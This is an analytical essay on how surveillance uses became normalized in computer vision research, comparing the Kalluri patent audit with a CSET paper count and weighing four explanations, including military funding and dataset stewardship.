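# How research communities normalize surveillance uses of machine learning

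## Background: computer vision, surveillance and normalization

Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that turns images and video into information, such as what is in a picture, where it is, and whether two pictures show the same thing. Some of its best-known methods find faces in a crowd, match a face to a name, or follow a person from one street camera to the next. Police forces, armies, shops and phone makers all use such methods. Some researchers who publish them name surveillance as the purpose on the first page, while others write only of "objects" and "scenes". Normalization is the process by which a use becomes so ordinary in a community that nobody expects a researcher to state or justify it. Critics argue that this has happened to surveillance in computer vision, and much of the debate is about definitions.

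### Four tasks and how researchers score them

Computer vision researchers divide their field into tasks, which are problems with an agreed input and output. Object detection, a general-purpose task, takes an image and returns a box and a label, such as "car", "dog" or "person", for each object in it. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) note in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* that a paper on object detection may improve detection of objects in general or of only one kind.

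*About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of more than a hundred face datasets, distinguishes several operations covered by the term "face recognition." Detection locates a face in an image. Verification (1:1) compares one face with one other, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification (1:N) compares one face with many and returns the closest matches, as when police search a mugshot collection. Someone unlocking a phone wants the match to succeed, but a person involved in a 1:N search may not know it is happening.

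Person re-identification means recognizing the same person in images from different cameras or times, without needing to know their name. Bell Labs' project page *Camera Re-ID* describes the aim as giving each person one unique ID, whichever camera captures them. Tracking follows a person or thing from frame to frame, and re-identification connects the tracks when someone leaves one camera's view and enters another's. A single successful face match then links a name to the whole trail.

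To compare methods, researchers use a benchmark dataset, a shared collection of images with known correct answers. The first large one for face recognition came in the 1990s from FERET, a US military program. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) reports that nobody could accurately compare the algorithms in the literature before then, because each group used its own pictures, mostly of fewer than 50 people. The FERET team gave researchers part of its database for development and held back the rest for tests. In a test, an algorithm receives a picture of an unknown person (the probe) and searches a set of known people (the gallery). The gallery held 317 people in August 1994 and 831 in March 1995.

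Two error rates summarize a system's performance. The false match rate, FP/(FP+TN), is the share of pairs showing different people that the system wrongly matches. The false non-match rate, FN/(FN+TP), is the share of pairs showing the same person that it fails to match. Raising the threshold, the similarity required for a match, lowers the first rate and raises the second, so error rates mean little unless the threshold is also reported. Raji and Fried recount that when researchers confronted Amazon with its product's poor results on some demographic groups, Amazon rescored the product at a higher threshold than the default its police clients were using.

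A good benchmark score can also mislead about how well a system works on the street. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 passers-by for ten wanted people and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would produce about a hundred false alarms and at most ten correct ones. Raji and Fried cite eight London trials between 2016 and 2018 in which 96 percent of the identifications were false, while academics kept reporting near-perfect benchmark results.

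### From paper to product

A published method can reach a working system by several routes, most of which leave little trace. The simplest is through code that authors post and anyone with the skill can run. *FarSight* (2023) presents a system for recognizing people at long range, developed for a US intelligence program, and uses three published methods as baselines: one for faces, one for gait, and a re-identification method that copes with changes of clothes.

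Trained models spread further because using them takes less expertise. Raji and Fried describe how sellers of face recognition moved from complete software packages to programming interfaces that let any developer add a trained model to a product. The model's maker then has little idea where it ends up. Datasets spread in the same way, and creators withdrew some after ethical criticism. A company that hires a laboratory's graduates also gains their knowledge, including what they never published.

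Progress unrelated to people can also take these routes. Acharya and colleagues examine Market-1501, a re-identification benchmark on which systems follow individuals across six cameras in a supermarket. The most cited re-identification paper of 2019 reported high performance on this benchmark and suggested that general-purpose improvements in training neural networks had contributed more to progress than anything specific to re-identification.

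Uses of computer vision research often leave no public trace, but patents do, because their citations are public and dated. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), the largest audit of the field, used these citations to link three decades of conference papers to the patents that cite them. The citations don't show other uses, such as a police department downloading code and running it.

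### Two senses of surveillance

Kalluri and colleagues take their definition from surveillance studies, a branch of social science. It defines surveillance as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people, whatever the purpose. In *Computer vision, surveillance, and social control*, Waelen (2023) mentions speed cameras, shop owners looking for shoplifters, employers checking that staff do not waste time, and technology companies recording what their users do. The argument for such a broad definition is that surveillance can cause harm even when it is not misused. Scholars in this tradition hold that the mere possibility of being monitored is enough to make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves.

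Acharya and colleagues define surveillance narrowly, as identifying, tracking or monitoring people. They chose six tasks (face recognition, person re-identification, crowd counting, and the recognition of actions, of emotions and of attempts to fool a face recognition system) after checking that reference pages and review papers mentioned surveillance applications for each. They left out tasks such as image denoising, which is used on ordinary photos as well as security footage, and they call their count conservative. A narrow definition is useful because a label that covered nearly every paper in the field would not help reviewers decide which submissions to worry about.

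A car that brakes for pedestrians is doing surveillance in the broad sense, because its camera uses data about people outside the car. Kalluri and colleagues give pedestrian detection with no explicit purpose as an example of modeling humans, and "pedestrian" is one of the words they use to identify surveillance patents. The car is not doing surveillance in the narrow sense, because it has no need to know who the pedestrians are or where they go next. Accordingly, Acharya and colleagues do not include "pedestrian detection" among their search terms. They do include "person detection", under re-identification, so two papers on much the same detector could be classified differently depending on which term they use. If somebody mounts that detector on a lamppost, stores its output and links it to the output from the next lamppost, it is surveillance in both senses.

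A method is dual-use if it serves both benign and harmful purposes. Acharya and colleagues give several examples. Crowd counting helps shops measure customer traffic and governments monitor protests. Software that detects masked or faked faces protects biometric logins, but it may also prevent journalists and activists from hiding their identities.

Framing is the choice of which purposes to mention and which words to use for them. For example, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has described one program in two accurate but different ways. *Video Linking and Intelligence from Non-Collaborative Sensors*, a program description, defines re-identification as matching "the same object" across a collection of videos, which might lead a reader to think only of inanimate things. *LINCing People, Vehicles, and Objects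 in Time and Place* (2024), the agency's announcement of the same program, puts people in the first phase of work, vehicles in the second, and generic objects only in the third.

### Three claims within normalization

Calling surveillance normalized in computer vision can mean that the use is common, that it needs no justification, or that it is hard to see in a paper's text. Any of these can be true without the others. Animal experiments are common in medicine, yet scientists must justify them to a committee. The FERET paper lists surveillance uses openly and treats them as needing no defense. A use can also be rare and hard to see in the text.

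Kalluri and colleagues make all three claims, with different kinds of evidence. They call surveillance a field-wide norm in the statistical sense that, for most of the institutions, countries and subfields they examined, more than half of the papers cited by patents are cited by at least one surveillance patent. This is evidence about frequency and about what inventors do with papers, not about what the community expects authors to explain. To support the claim that the surveillance use is hard to see, they read documents closely and found authors who write only about objects while their figures or datasets show people.

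Kalluri and colleagues base their claim about justification on an inference that the modeling of humans has become so pervasive that the field must widely accept it. They may be right, but an author may also leave surveillance out from embarrassment, for lack of space, or because it never came to mind, and a count of patents cannot distinguish these reasons. Better evidence would be what reviewers ask authors to explain and what happens to authors who don't.

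### Government programs for recognizing faces

American security agencies have paid for face recognition from the start. Raji and Fried begin their history in 1964 with Woodrow Bledsoe, who used funding from an undisclosed intelligence agency to try to match a suspect's photograph to a book of mugshots by computer. Bledsoe's method reduced each face to a list of distances between its features and could handle about 40 pictures an hour. For the next three decades researchers were short of data and had to hire models and photographers to collect it.

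FERET, which began in 1993, relieved the shortage. The Defense Department's counterdrug technology program sponsored it through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and the Army Research Laboratory ran it. According to Raji and Fried, the dataset received $6.5 million in funding and grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people. The laboratory shared the images on request, but only within the United States, because of legal questions about people's rights to images of their own faces. Even so, more than 50 researchers had access by May 1996. FERET is the most cited dataset in Raji and Fried's survey.

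Phillips and colleagues state in the FERET report that the program's mission is to assist security, intelligence and law enforcement personnel. The tasks they list are searching mug books with surveillance photos, monitoring airports and border crossings for particular individuals, and logging a person's appearances in surveillance video. They then list cash machines and driver's licenses under other possible uses.

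In 2000 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, began testing commercial products in the same way. The first round used 13,872 images of about 1,462 people. By 2013 the test included 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that new participants must now reach a minimum accuracy at verification before NIST will test them on identification.

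DARPA wanted to recognize people who were not posing. In Route Fifty's *Agency aims to ID from afar* (1999), program manager David Gunning explained that a computer could catalog repeat visitors to a building to help guard against terrorists scouting it. DARPA's call for proposals, *Human Identification at a Distance* (2000), offered about $50 million over four years. Jonathon Phillips, the lead author of the FERET report, managed the program. The program description, preserved by the digital rights group EFF as *Human ID at a Distance (HumanID)*, includes an operational trial of face recognition at 25 to 150 feet and plans for a round-the-clock system that would combine face and gait recognition.

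HumanID ended in the fall of 2003. It shared an office with Total Information Awareness, a counterterrorism data project that the government had shut down, but a person interviewed by The Washington Times (2004) thought HumanID would have ended anyway because gait recognition was nowhere near ready for use.

IARPA's Janus program targeted a different kind of picture, the uncontrolled photographs and video that people post and broadcast. The program's own page, *Janus*, presents the work as help for intelligence analysts with too many images to examine, and names the University of Maryland and the University of Southern California among the main contractors. From 2015 the program also released a series of public benchmarks for researchers. Klare, Klein and colleagues (2015) introduced the first at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the field's leading venue. Whitelam,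 Taborsky and colleagues (2017), in *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset*, released the next under a Creative Commons license so that researchers could share it freely.

Gizmodo's *The FBI Tested Facial Recognition Software on Americans for Years* describes documents, obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union, that show FBI and Pentagon officials working toward facial recognition through street cameras, drones and police body cameras. A student could score a new network on a Janus benchmark without knowing about this work.

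In November 2021, IARPA took up HumanID's goal again, at longer range, with a program planned to run for 48 months called Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR). IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025), a summary sheet, describes software that recognizes people by face, gait and body shape from 300 meters or more, through turbulent air, and from watchtowers or drones, for missions such as counterterrorism and border security. ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Biometric Technology Research Program* (2022) lists the teams that won contracts, including four universities. The program's dataset, as the FarSight researchers describe it, has 1,055 people, fewer than FERET had, but more footage, with over 350,000 images and 1,300 hours of video, all shot outdoors.

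Programs like BRIAR also help determine which research problems count as important. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes identifying people from the air as an important and fast-emerging research area, and cites the existence of BRIAR as evidence.

Raji and Fried conclude from this history that face recognition is a military and carceral technology, and that talk of benign commercial uses reframes its purpose. The record supports them on the identification of faces in the United States, but it is thinner elsewhere. The most cited early dataset in their survey, *Picture of Facial Affect* (1976), is a collection of emotional expressions, a type of dataset that often came from psychology. Kalluri and colleagues extend the claim about origins to computer vision as a whole, but one of the two works they cite for it is Raji and Fried's survey, which covers only still photographs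 of faces.

The funding also doesn't explain why some authors leave surveillance out of their papers, because researchers who received it have often mentioned surveillance in theirs. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), the FarSight team's later paper, opens its introduction by listing law enforcement, border security and wide-area surveillance among the applications.

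## Four explanations of how surveillance became ordinary in the field

Critics and defenders of computer vision have offered four explanations of how surveillance became ordinary in the field: what the field rewards, the generality of its methods, the neglect of datasets after release, and military funding. More than one could be true.

### The field-norm view

Kalluri and colleagues, whose audit links papers to patents, put the cause inside the research community. Their argument runs like this:

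1. When reviewers accept a paper at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, they endorse it as work the community values.
2. Most of the papers that the team read closely extract data about people, and the authors treat this as a strength.
3. Most of the papers that patents cite have at least one surveillance patent downstream, and this holds across institutions, countries and subfields.
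4. Authors describe their own work in papers and patents, so the uses they name are ones they foresaw.
5. Surveillance therefore follows from what the field rewards, and stopping a few bad actors would leave the cause in place.

The third premise answers a common reply, that a few rogue laboratories do the harm while everyone else pursues neutral knowledge.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Authors foresee the uses they name in their own papers, but a stranger may file a patent citing one of those papers years later. Kalluri and colleagues write that researchers did this work whether or not they were aware of its consequences, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that authors "fully anticipated" the surveillance uses.

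The first premise is also open to some doubt. Reviewers who accept a paper on a pedestrian detector may be rewarding its accuracy without caring what it detects. Kalluri and colleagues could reply that this indifference is how normalization appears to people in the field. The distinction still matters, because a question on a submission form might be enough to make reviewers notice surveillance if the field merely tolerates it, but will do much less if the field values it.

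Jathan Sadowski takes the critics' side in "Computer-vision research is hiding its role in creating 'Big Brother' technologies" (the title as Monash University lists it), a commentary that *Nature* published with the final version of the audit in 2025. In a passage quoted in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, he sees "an intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance by armies, police and companies. Abeba Birhane, who co-wrote the audit, suggested in an announcement from Trinity College Dublin that vision researchers could conscientiously object and collectively cancel surveillance projects, which makes sense only if they have a choice about the norm.

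In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe the norm as newcomers saw it. When they began graduate school, they read the audit and news reports about computer vision in war, and noticed that the vision researchers around them stressed benefits over risks. When they raised this, senior researchers encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the technologies, and some warned them against becoming merely the "ethics person" in their area. The evidence is 16 hours of discussion among three people at private American universities who had already read the audit and knew what to look for, but it shows directly what colleagues expect one another to bring up.

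### The general-purpose view

No single paper sets out the opposing case in full. Its premises come from talks, interviews and ethics statements by people who work on faces:

1. Methods that recognize or track people have many uses, including unlocking devices, finding missing people and clearing the wrongly accused.
2. Researchers cannot know, when they publish, which uses other people will pursue.
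3. Whoever deploys a system chooses its purpose and safeguards, and so answers for the result.
4. Restricting research because some users behave badly would sacrifice the benefits and damage the open exchange that science needs.
5. An author who presents a general method therefore has no particular use to defend, and hides nothing by leaving surveillance out.

The second premise has support outside the field. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, a study of how AI research spreads between civilian and defense work, notes that researchers and developers lack knowledge of how others will use their technologies. The fourth premise comes from Anil Jain of Michigan State University, a well-known biometrics researcher. Jain warned against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange," according to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*.

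Jain's career shows how hard it can be to separate the exchange from the users. In August 2018, according to Coda Story, Jain gave a speech on facial recognition at a biometrics conference in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, while China was detaining around a million Uyghurs and other minorities in the region. Jain also sat on the conference's advisory board.

Matthew Turk, who helped invent Eigenfaces, an early face recognition method, accepts some of these premises but rejects the conclusion. In *Is FG Enabling a Surveillance Dystopia?* (2020), a keynote to a conference on face and gesture recognition, Turk lists the reasons that first drew researchers to the problem. Faces were a standard test of object recognition and a way into the neuroscience of perception, people said that computers could not recognize them, and researchers were curious. This account differs from the history in which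 intelligence and defense agencies drove the work. Turk dates significant government investment to the period after the September 2001 attacks, although FERET had begun eight years earlier.

Turk also describes how, in January 2001, the company Viisage and its partners used a system based on Eigenfaces to scan about 70,000 people entering the Super Bowl in Tampa, without the public's knowledge. The system picked out 19 people as possible matches for people with outstanding warrants, and police arrested none of them. Turk concludes that researchers have a special responsibility to understand and explain the harmful implications of what they make, and that "We just do research" is no excuse. Turk also rejects what the talk calls the Luddite extreme.

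Some authors now mention the surveillance use while still presenting their work as general-purpose. *FunFace (2026)* introduces a training method for recognizing faces in low-quality images. Its ethics statement lists authentication as a benign application and acknowledges that the same improvement may enhance surveillance that limits people's rights.

Luca Soldaini, who also co-wrote the audit, disputes that benign uses can be kept separate from surveillance. In 404 Media's *How the "Surveillance AI Pipeline" Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Soldaini points out that self-driving cars record pedestrians without their consent and that police have asked for this footage as evidence. This is a good argument about storing the recordings, but it is weaker when applied to the software that detects pedestrians.

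### The stewardship view

What happens to data after somebody has collected it is the subject of Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*. They studied close to 1,000 papers citing three datasets of faces or pedestrians, and argue that attention to how researchers create a dataset misses much of the harm:

1. A dataset is both a tool for one task and raw material for others.
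2. Reusing it costs far less than collecting new data, so an ethically dubious derivative is cheap to make.
3. Licenses often fail to restrict what people do with derivatives and trained models, and taking the original offline does not recall the copies.
4. The ethical problems change as technology and social standards change.
5. Responsibility should therefore extend over the dataset's whole life, and creators should share it with users, conferences and the wider research community.

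Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of face images from 2007, illustrates the fourth premise. Early methods performed so badly on it that nobody could have built a useful product with them, and the dangers of commercial use became pressing only as accuracy rose. An ethics reviewer in 2007 would have had to predict a decade of technical progress to foresee those dangers.

Peng and colleagues aim to reduce harm, and they support better practice when data is created too. Their argument explains normalization only by extension. If nobody is responsible for what others do with a release, there is nobody to ask about it, and researchers who reuse the data can treat its creators' choices as settled.

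The extension works better for some datasets than others. DukeMTMC was a benchmark for tracking many people across several cameras. Other researchers cropped it into DukeMTMC-ReID, a re-identification benchmark, using a process that could apparently be fully automated, and the derivative became much more popular than the original. Peng and colleagues count this as a new application. But the original was already designed for following people from camera to camera, so poor stewardship can explain how far the data spread but not why anyone wanted it.

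### The funding view

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, look at what comes before the paper. They studied the US Defense Department's solicitations, which are public calls for research proposals, and argue that the money comes with a way of thinking about the work:

1. Some universities depend heavily on military money. Carnegie Mellon gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department.
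2. The department classes part of what it funds as basic research, meaning work without specific applications in mind.
3. Calls for basic research still favor proposals that serve military needs, so applicants learn to describe their problems in those terms.
4. The label allows researchers to think of their work as unconnected to its military use.
5. The agencies in turn take up whatever topics are popular in academic research, so each side enlists the other.

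The study started from 46,175 solicitations issued on the US government's grants website between late 2007 and late 2023. The Defense Department issued 9,292 of them. The team kept only the 7,187 PDF files, since the other formats held mostly budgets, templates and instructions. To choose which documents to read closely, the team built a searchable database, grouped solicitations with nearly identical titles to find recurring programs, and used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts text by which words tend to occur together.

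Three of the recurring programs are labeled basic research: one for university teams, one for individual faculty members, and Minerva, which funds social science. The 2024 call for the faculty fellowship quotes the official definition of basic research and immediately requires relevance to "long-term national security needs." An Army call for basic research suggests that research on laser sensing could help with artillery targeting.

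Widder and colleagues also found a recurring device that they label "one small problem." A call praises a method, identifies an obstacle to using it in realistic conditions, and presents that obstacle as the reason for more research. For example, a 2021 call describes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as dramatically successful at chess and Go, then raises doubts about whether it works on practical problems.

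On technical methods, universities often influenced the military. Funding calls from 2017 and 2018 cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the family of neural network methods behind modern AI, and several barred applicants from using it. After about 2020, the calls described AI as inevitable but still listed its faults. This fits the fifth premise better than it fits the view that the military sets the agenda and academics follow.

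The examples closest to surveillance come from DARPA. A search for "AI" returned 101 DARPA calls, dated March 2010 to June 2023. In the earliest, for a program called Mind's Eye, DARPA requested a smart camera for unmanned ground vehicles. The camera was to recognize actions such as a person leaving a building, learn what is normal in a scene, and send text alerts about anything of interest. DARPA stated that it should be able to perform surveillance in operational missions. In a 2022 call, DARPA sought software that learns from a human analyst while the two examine images and video together, including for "pattern of life" analysis, the study of people's routines.

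A solicitation shows what an agency hoped to buy, but not who won the money, what they did with it or how they described the results. Widder and colleagues acknowledge this, call their findings indicative, and suggest extending the work by studying the contracts awarded. A second gap matters more for normalization. The calls with explicit surveillance goals are mostly DARPA's open calls for military applications, whereas the argument about moral shelter concerns calls labeled basic research. Showing that this label keeps authors from mentioning surveillance would require comparing the calls with the papers they funded. The FarSight team did name surveillance applications, but its program had an operational goal, so the label hardly applied.

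### What researchers say in surveys

All four explanations depend on assumptions about what researchers think, and two surveys have asked them. In 2020, *Nature* surveyed 480 people who work on facial recognition, computer vision and AI, two-thirds of them in Europe and North America. Biometric Update reports that more than 40 percent wanted a ban on real-time mass surveillance with facial recognition. Respondents were fairly comfortable with airport identity checks, police forensics and unlocking phones, but much less comfortable with companies tracking people in public places.

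The 480 respondents disagreed about research as well as its uses. About a quarter accepted biometric research on vulnerable groups if the subjects consented, while 71 percent thought it was or might be unethical. Only 193 wanted specific informed consent from the people whose pictures are used in face recognition research. Just under half said such research should need approval from an ethics board, but far fewer were confident that the boards could assess it properly.

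Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in the fall of 2019. They contacted 3,030 people, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least some of the questions. Minerva, one of the three programs in the study of solicitations, paid for part of the survey. Respondents put preventing mass surveillance among the five most important problems for governments and companies to manage. Yet only 20 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, compared with 58 percent for lethal autonomous weapons and 6 percent for military logistics. The average response on surveillance was close to indifference, at −0.3 on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

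That gap between the problem and the work is roughly what one would expect under the general-purpose view, since people can fear mass surveillance and still think colleagues are free to build the tools. It also fits the field-norm view, on which building them has become unremarkable. The surveys give less support to the idea that researchers see nothing to justify. Of those who opposed colleagues working on surveillance, only 4 percent said they would do nothing if their own organization took it up, and most said they would avoid the project, complain to a superior and sign a petition, though they may not act on what they told a survey. Fifty-nine percent of all respondents agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of risky work before publishing it.

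Neither survey asked what researchers write in their papers or expect others to write. Researchers can be uneasy in private and still follow a convention of silence. Raman and colleagues describe something similar in fellow students who were curious about the social impact of research but emotionally distant from it. Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell, told *Nature* that some researchers still believe such concerns do not apply to them, but she also saw a "real awakening" among scientists.

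### Where the explanations disagree

The four explanations make different predictions on five points. The first four points can be tested against the record of computer vision, and the fifth extends the explanations beyond the cases they were made for.

1. How much of the field is surveillance? On the field-norm view it is most of it, including papers that never mention people. Defenders of general-purpose research would expect a large share only under a broad definition. The stewardship view implies that any count made at publication will be too low, because later users add applications. If funding is the main cause, surveillance work should cluster around military and intelligence money.

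2. What do patents show? For Kalluri and colleagues they reveal purposes that the field already had. If methods are truly general, the same papers should also turn up in many patents unrelated to surveillance. Stewardship predicts long delays and many uses that reach products through derivatives and leave no citation. The funding view predicts more surveillance patents downstream of papers with defense money, but the audit sorted papers by institution, country, subfield and year, and not by funder.

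3. Does the wording conceal anything? The field-norm view predicts that authors call people "objects" out of shared habit, whoever pays them. The general-purpose view predicts that "object" appears where a method really does work on any object, and that authors building something specifically for surveillance say so. On the stewardship view, authors leave out uses they did not foresee. The funding view predicts plain language in the call for proposals and abstract language in the paper that results.

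4. Do withdrawal and review work? If the norm is strong, reviewers share it and will let most papers through. Stewardship is the most hopeful view here, since it predicts that withdrawals fail when they are vague and succeed better when creators explain them and conferences enforce them. Someone who holds that users answer for uses would put more faith in laws on deployment. On the funding view, neither remedy does much while the money stays the same.

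5. Does the pattern carry over to frontier AI companies? The general-purpose view predicts that they will present their models as tools with many uses and make customers responsible for misuse. The field-norm view predicts that staff will stop explaining a sensitive use once it is routine among their peers. Stewardship makes the form of release decisive, because a company can cut off a customer who reaches a model through its servers but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The funding view predicts that a company's descriptions of military and intelligence uses will shift as it takes on government contracts.

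## How much of computer vision is surveillance research

Kalluri and colleagues found that 90 percent of the computer vision papers they read extract data about humans. Acharya and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted 5.5 percent of papers as visual surveillance research. In Trinity College Dublin's announcement, Abeba Birhane contrasted the Kalluri study's findings with the "general narrative" that only a small portion of the research is harmful. The CSET count is about the closest thing to a figure supporting that narrative.

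Most of the gap comes from what each team chose to count, and a smaller part from which papers they looked at.

### A hundred papers, read line by line

For each year from 2010 to 2020, Kalluri and colleagues picked ten pairs at random, each a paper from that year's Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) and a patent that cites it. They report a total of 100 papers and 100 patents, although ten pairs a year for eleven years would make 110.

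Six people, some from computer vision and some from outside it, read the documents line by line, including the figures. They noted what kind of data each technology worked on and built their list of categories as they read. They set only two categories in advance, so as not to overlook work that resists surveillance. One was for technology that handles only non-human data. The other was for technology that leaves all the data under the control of the person it describes, and no paper or patent fit it.

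The final categories are ordered from most to least focused on a person's body. The numbers are percentages of the 100 papers and of the 100 patents.

| Category | What it covers | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | Mostly faces, including eyes and expressions | 35 | 27 |
| Bodies | People walking, shopping or at events | 36 | 38 |
| Human spaces | Homes, offices, roads, town squares, borders | 18 | 16 |
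| Other socially salient data | Traces of identity, status, preferences or location | 1 | 5 |
| Unspecified | "Images" or "objects", with no sign whether people are included | 9 | 13 |
| Non-human data only | Work confined to things other than people | 1 | 1 |

The first four rows add up to the 90 percent for papers and to 86 percent for patents. Bodies and body parts alone account for 71 percent of papers.

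Each document got one code, for the most focused kind of data in it. A paper about rooms that also analyzes the faces of the people in them would go under body parts. Sometimes a single sentence or figure determined the code. This rule pushes documents toward the top of the table, so a paper presented as general can end up in the same row as one on tracking shoppers.

More than one person coded half of the documents, and the coders discussed any disagreement until they reached consensus. Each of the other documents had only one coder. Discussion is a sensible way to catch details that one reader missed, such as a label in tiny print. But Kalluri and colleagues don't report how often the coders disagreed before they talked, a figure that would show how much of the result depends on judgment.

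The coders also recorded where each technology sends its data and what the data is for, but they left both out of the percentages because the documents cover them less consistently. So the 90 percent includes any method that handles data about people or the places they live in, whatever its purpose. It would include both a game that tracks the player's arms and a camera that tracks migrants.

Some descriptions of the result are stronger than this. Kalluri and colleagues write that 68 percent of the papers and patents together focus explicitly on surveillance of bodies and body parts, which is true only if surveillance is defined broadly. A Scimex headline said that most computer vision research is "for spying on people," but the coding cannot support that because it did not record what the research was for.

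The pairs also allow a small test of the stewardship view, which holds that later users add applications the original researchers never planned. If that were the main explanation, the patents should involve people more often than the papers they cite. The patents involve people slightly less often, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. In some pairs, a paper that never discusses people led to a patent explicitly for monitoring them. More commonly, the paper already dealt with people, often with their faces, and the patent applied it to human data in general or to unspecified data. However, a patent is only one kind of later use, and the stewardship argument is mostly about datasets.

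### A language model and 260,000 papers

The CSET team worked from a merged collection of more than 100 million publications. A classifier trained on preprints identified roughly 260,000 computer vision papers published in English between 2015 and 2019. A second model, SciREX, extracted the names of research tasks from the papers' titles and abstracts. It was trained on data from Papers With Code, a website that tracked AI benchmarks.

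For 2019 alone, the model produced over a million task terms from 68,400 papers, and nearly all the terms were rare. Acharya and colleagues reviewed the hundred most common. General-purpose tasks such as object detection appeared in about half the papers. Tasks tied to one application were much rarer, and the most common application was the surveillance of people.

They took four of their six tasks from this review. They added the other two, crowd counting and the detection of attempts to fool face recognition ("face spoofing"), because the number of papers on both was growing quickly. They then searched for synonyms, since different groups use different names for the same task, such as "activity recognition" and "HAR", and stopped after three rounds with 39 terms. A paper counted as visual surveillance if the model found any of these terms in it.

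The total was about 14,000 papers, or 5.5 percent.

The team excluded many topics. They left out vehicle re-identification because it concerns cars, and face alignment because it is a preparatory step that also serves photo filters. They also left out anomaly detection, which has uses in many fields, and gesture recognition for video games. More surprisingly, they excluded the terms "video surveillance" and "public safety", reasoning that neither names a particular research problem and both can cover work on vehicles.

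Leaving general terms such as "video surveillance" out of the count of surveillance research makes little difference. With them included, surveillance research's share would still have been under 7 percent. About a quarter of the papers that used these terms were already in the count.

The definition is also broad in places. The 39 terms include "face detection", which does not identify anyone, and emotion recognition, which can be used on volunteers in a laboratory. Counting only research on identifying or following particular individuals would give a figure below 5.5 percent.

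Researchers at Chinese institutions produced more than a third of both computer vision and surveillance papers, and their share of the surveillance papers rose from 36 percent in 2015 to 42 percent in 2019. China's large share mostly reflects how much computer vision research it does. In 2019, about 6 percent of Chinese computer vision papers were on surveillance tasks, compared with 4 percent in the United States and the European Union and 7 to 8 percent in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The United States is second to China if every paper with an American author counts in full, but India overtakes it if papers are divided among their authors' countries, because more than half of the American papers had foreign co-authors.

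These figures do little to support the view that military money is the main cause. American defense and intelligence agencies paid for much of the early work on faces, yet the American share was among the lowest. This evidence is weak because the team sorted papers by country, not by funder, and a few well-funded American programs could matter a lot without noticeably changing the national average.

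The share of surveillance papers hardly changed over the five years, but the mix of tasks did. Face recognition was the largest task, with over a thousand papers in 2019, and it grew slowly. Person re-identification, the hardest of the six tasks to separate from surveillance in the narrow sense, grew about 40 percent a year, from 150 papers in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019. Chinese researchers wrote 56 percent of the re-identification papers over the period and almost two-thirds of them in 2019. Crowd analysis and spoofing detection grew at similar rates but remained small, with 189 and 83 papers in 2019.

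### Five invented papers under both schemes

Applying both schemes to the same papers makes them easier to compare. Suppose a conference accepts five: one on face recognition, one on pedestrian detection for cars, one on segmenting indoor scenes (labeling every pixel as wall, chair, floor and so on), one on image denoising and one on finding tumors in scans.

| Invented paper | Does it extract data about humans? | Is it one of the six surveillance tasks? |
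|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Yes, body parts | Yes |
| Pedestrian detection for cars | Yes, bodies | No |
| Indoor scene segmentation | Yes, human spaces | No |
| Image denoising | Unspecified, so not counted | No |
| Tumor detection | Yes, body parts | No |
| Total | 4 of 5 (80 percent) | 1 of 5 (20 percent) |

Nothing about the papers has changed between the columns, and the definition alone has produced a fourfold gap.

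Several of these entries could be coded differently. A tumor is part of a human body, but Kalluri and colleagues describe the body-parts category mainly in terms of faces and of recognizing what people are doing, so a coder might reasonably hesitate over a scan. Without the tumor paper, the total is three. If the denoising paper shows its results on photographs of a family, a coder who reads the figures could put it under bodies, which could raise the total to five. The other column is less flexible, but it depends on vocabulary. If the pedestrian paper's abstract contained the words "person detection", that column's total would rise from one to two.

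The two teams disagree most deeply about the indoor scene paper. Kalluri and colleagues argue that software for analyzing homes and offices turns places where people live into something to record and categorize. This argument has some force when the data leaves the home. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, maps the inside of a home and may send the map to its maker, though someone who builds one will find the argument far-fetched. Indoor scene papers usually don't specify whether the data will leave the home.

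### How much each difference explains

The five papers isolate the effect of definition, but the two estimates differ sixteenfold, and narrowing the categories in the hand-coded sample does not close that gap. Excluding human spaces and the other traces lowers the share of papers from 90 percent to 71 percent. Counting only faces and other body parts lowers it to 35 percent, which is still six times the CSET figure.

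Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how each study classified papers. The CSET model counted a paper only if its title or abstract named a surveillance task. Kalluri and colleagues counted a paper if any part of it claimed or demonstrated that the method works on people. Suppose a paper detects eighty kinds of object, including "person", and its first figure shows a street scene. The CSET model would classify it as general-purpose research, but the hand coders may well classify it as research on human bodies. General-purpose tasks appeared in about half of all computer vision papers in 2019, so if half of those papers show people in their examples, this rule alone changes the classification of about 25 percent of the field's papers.

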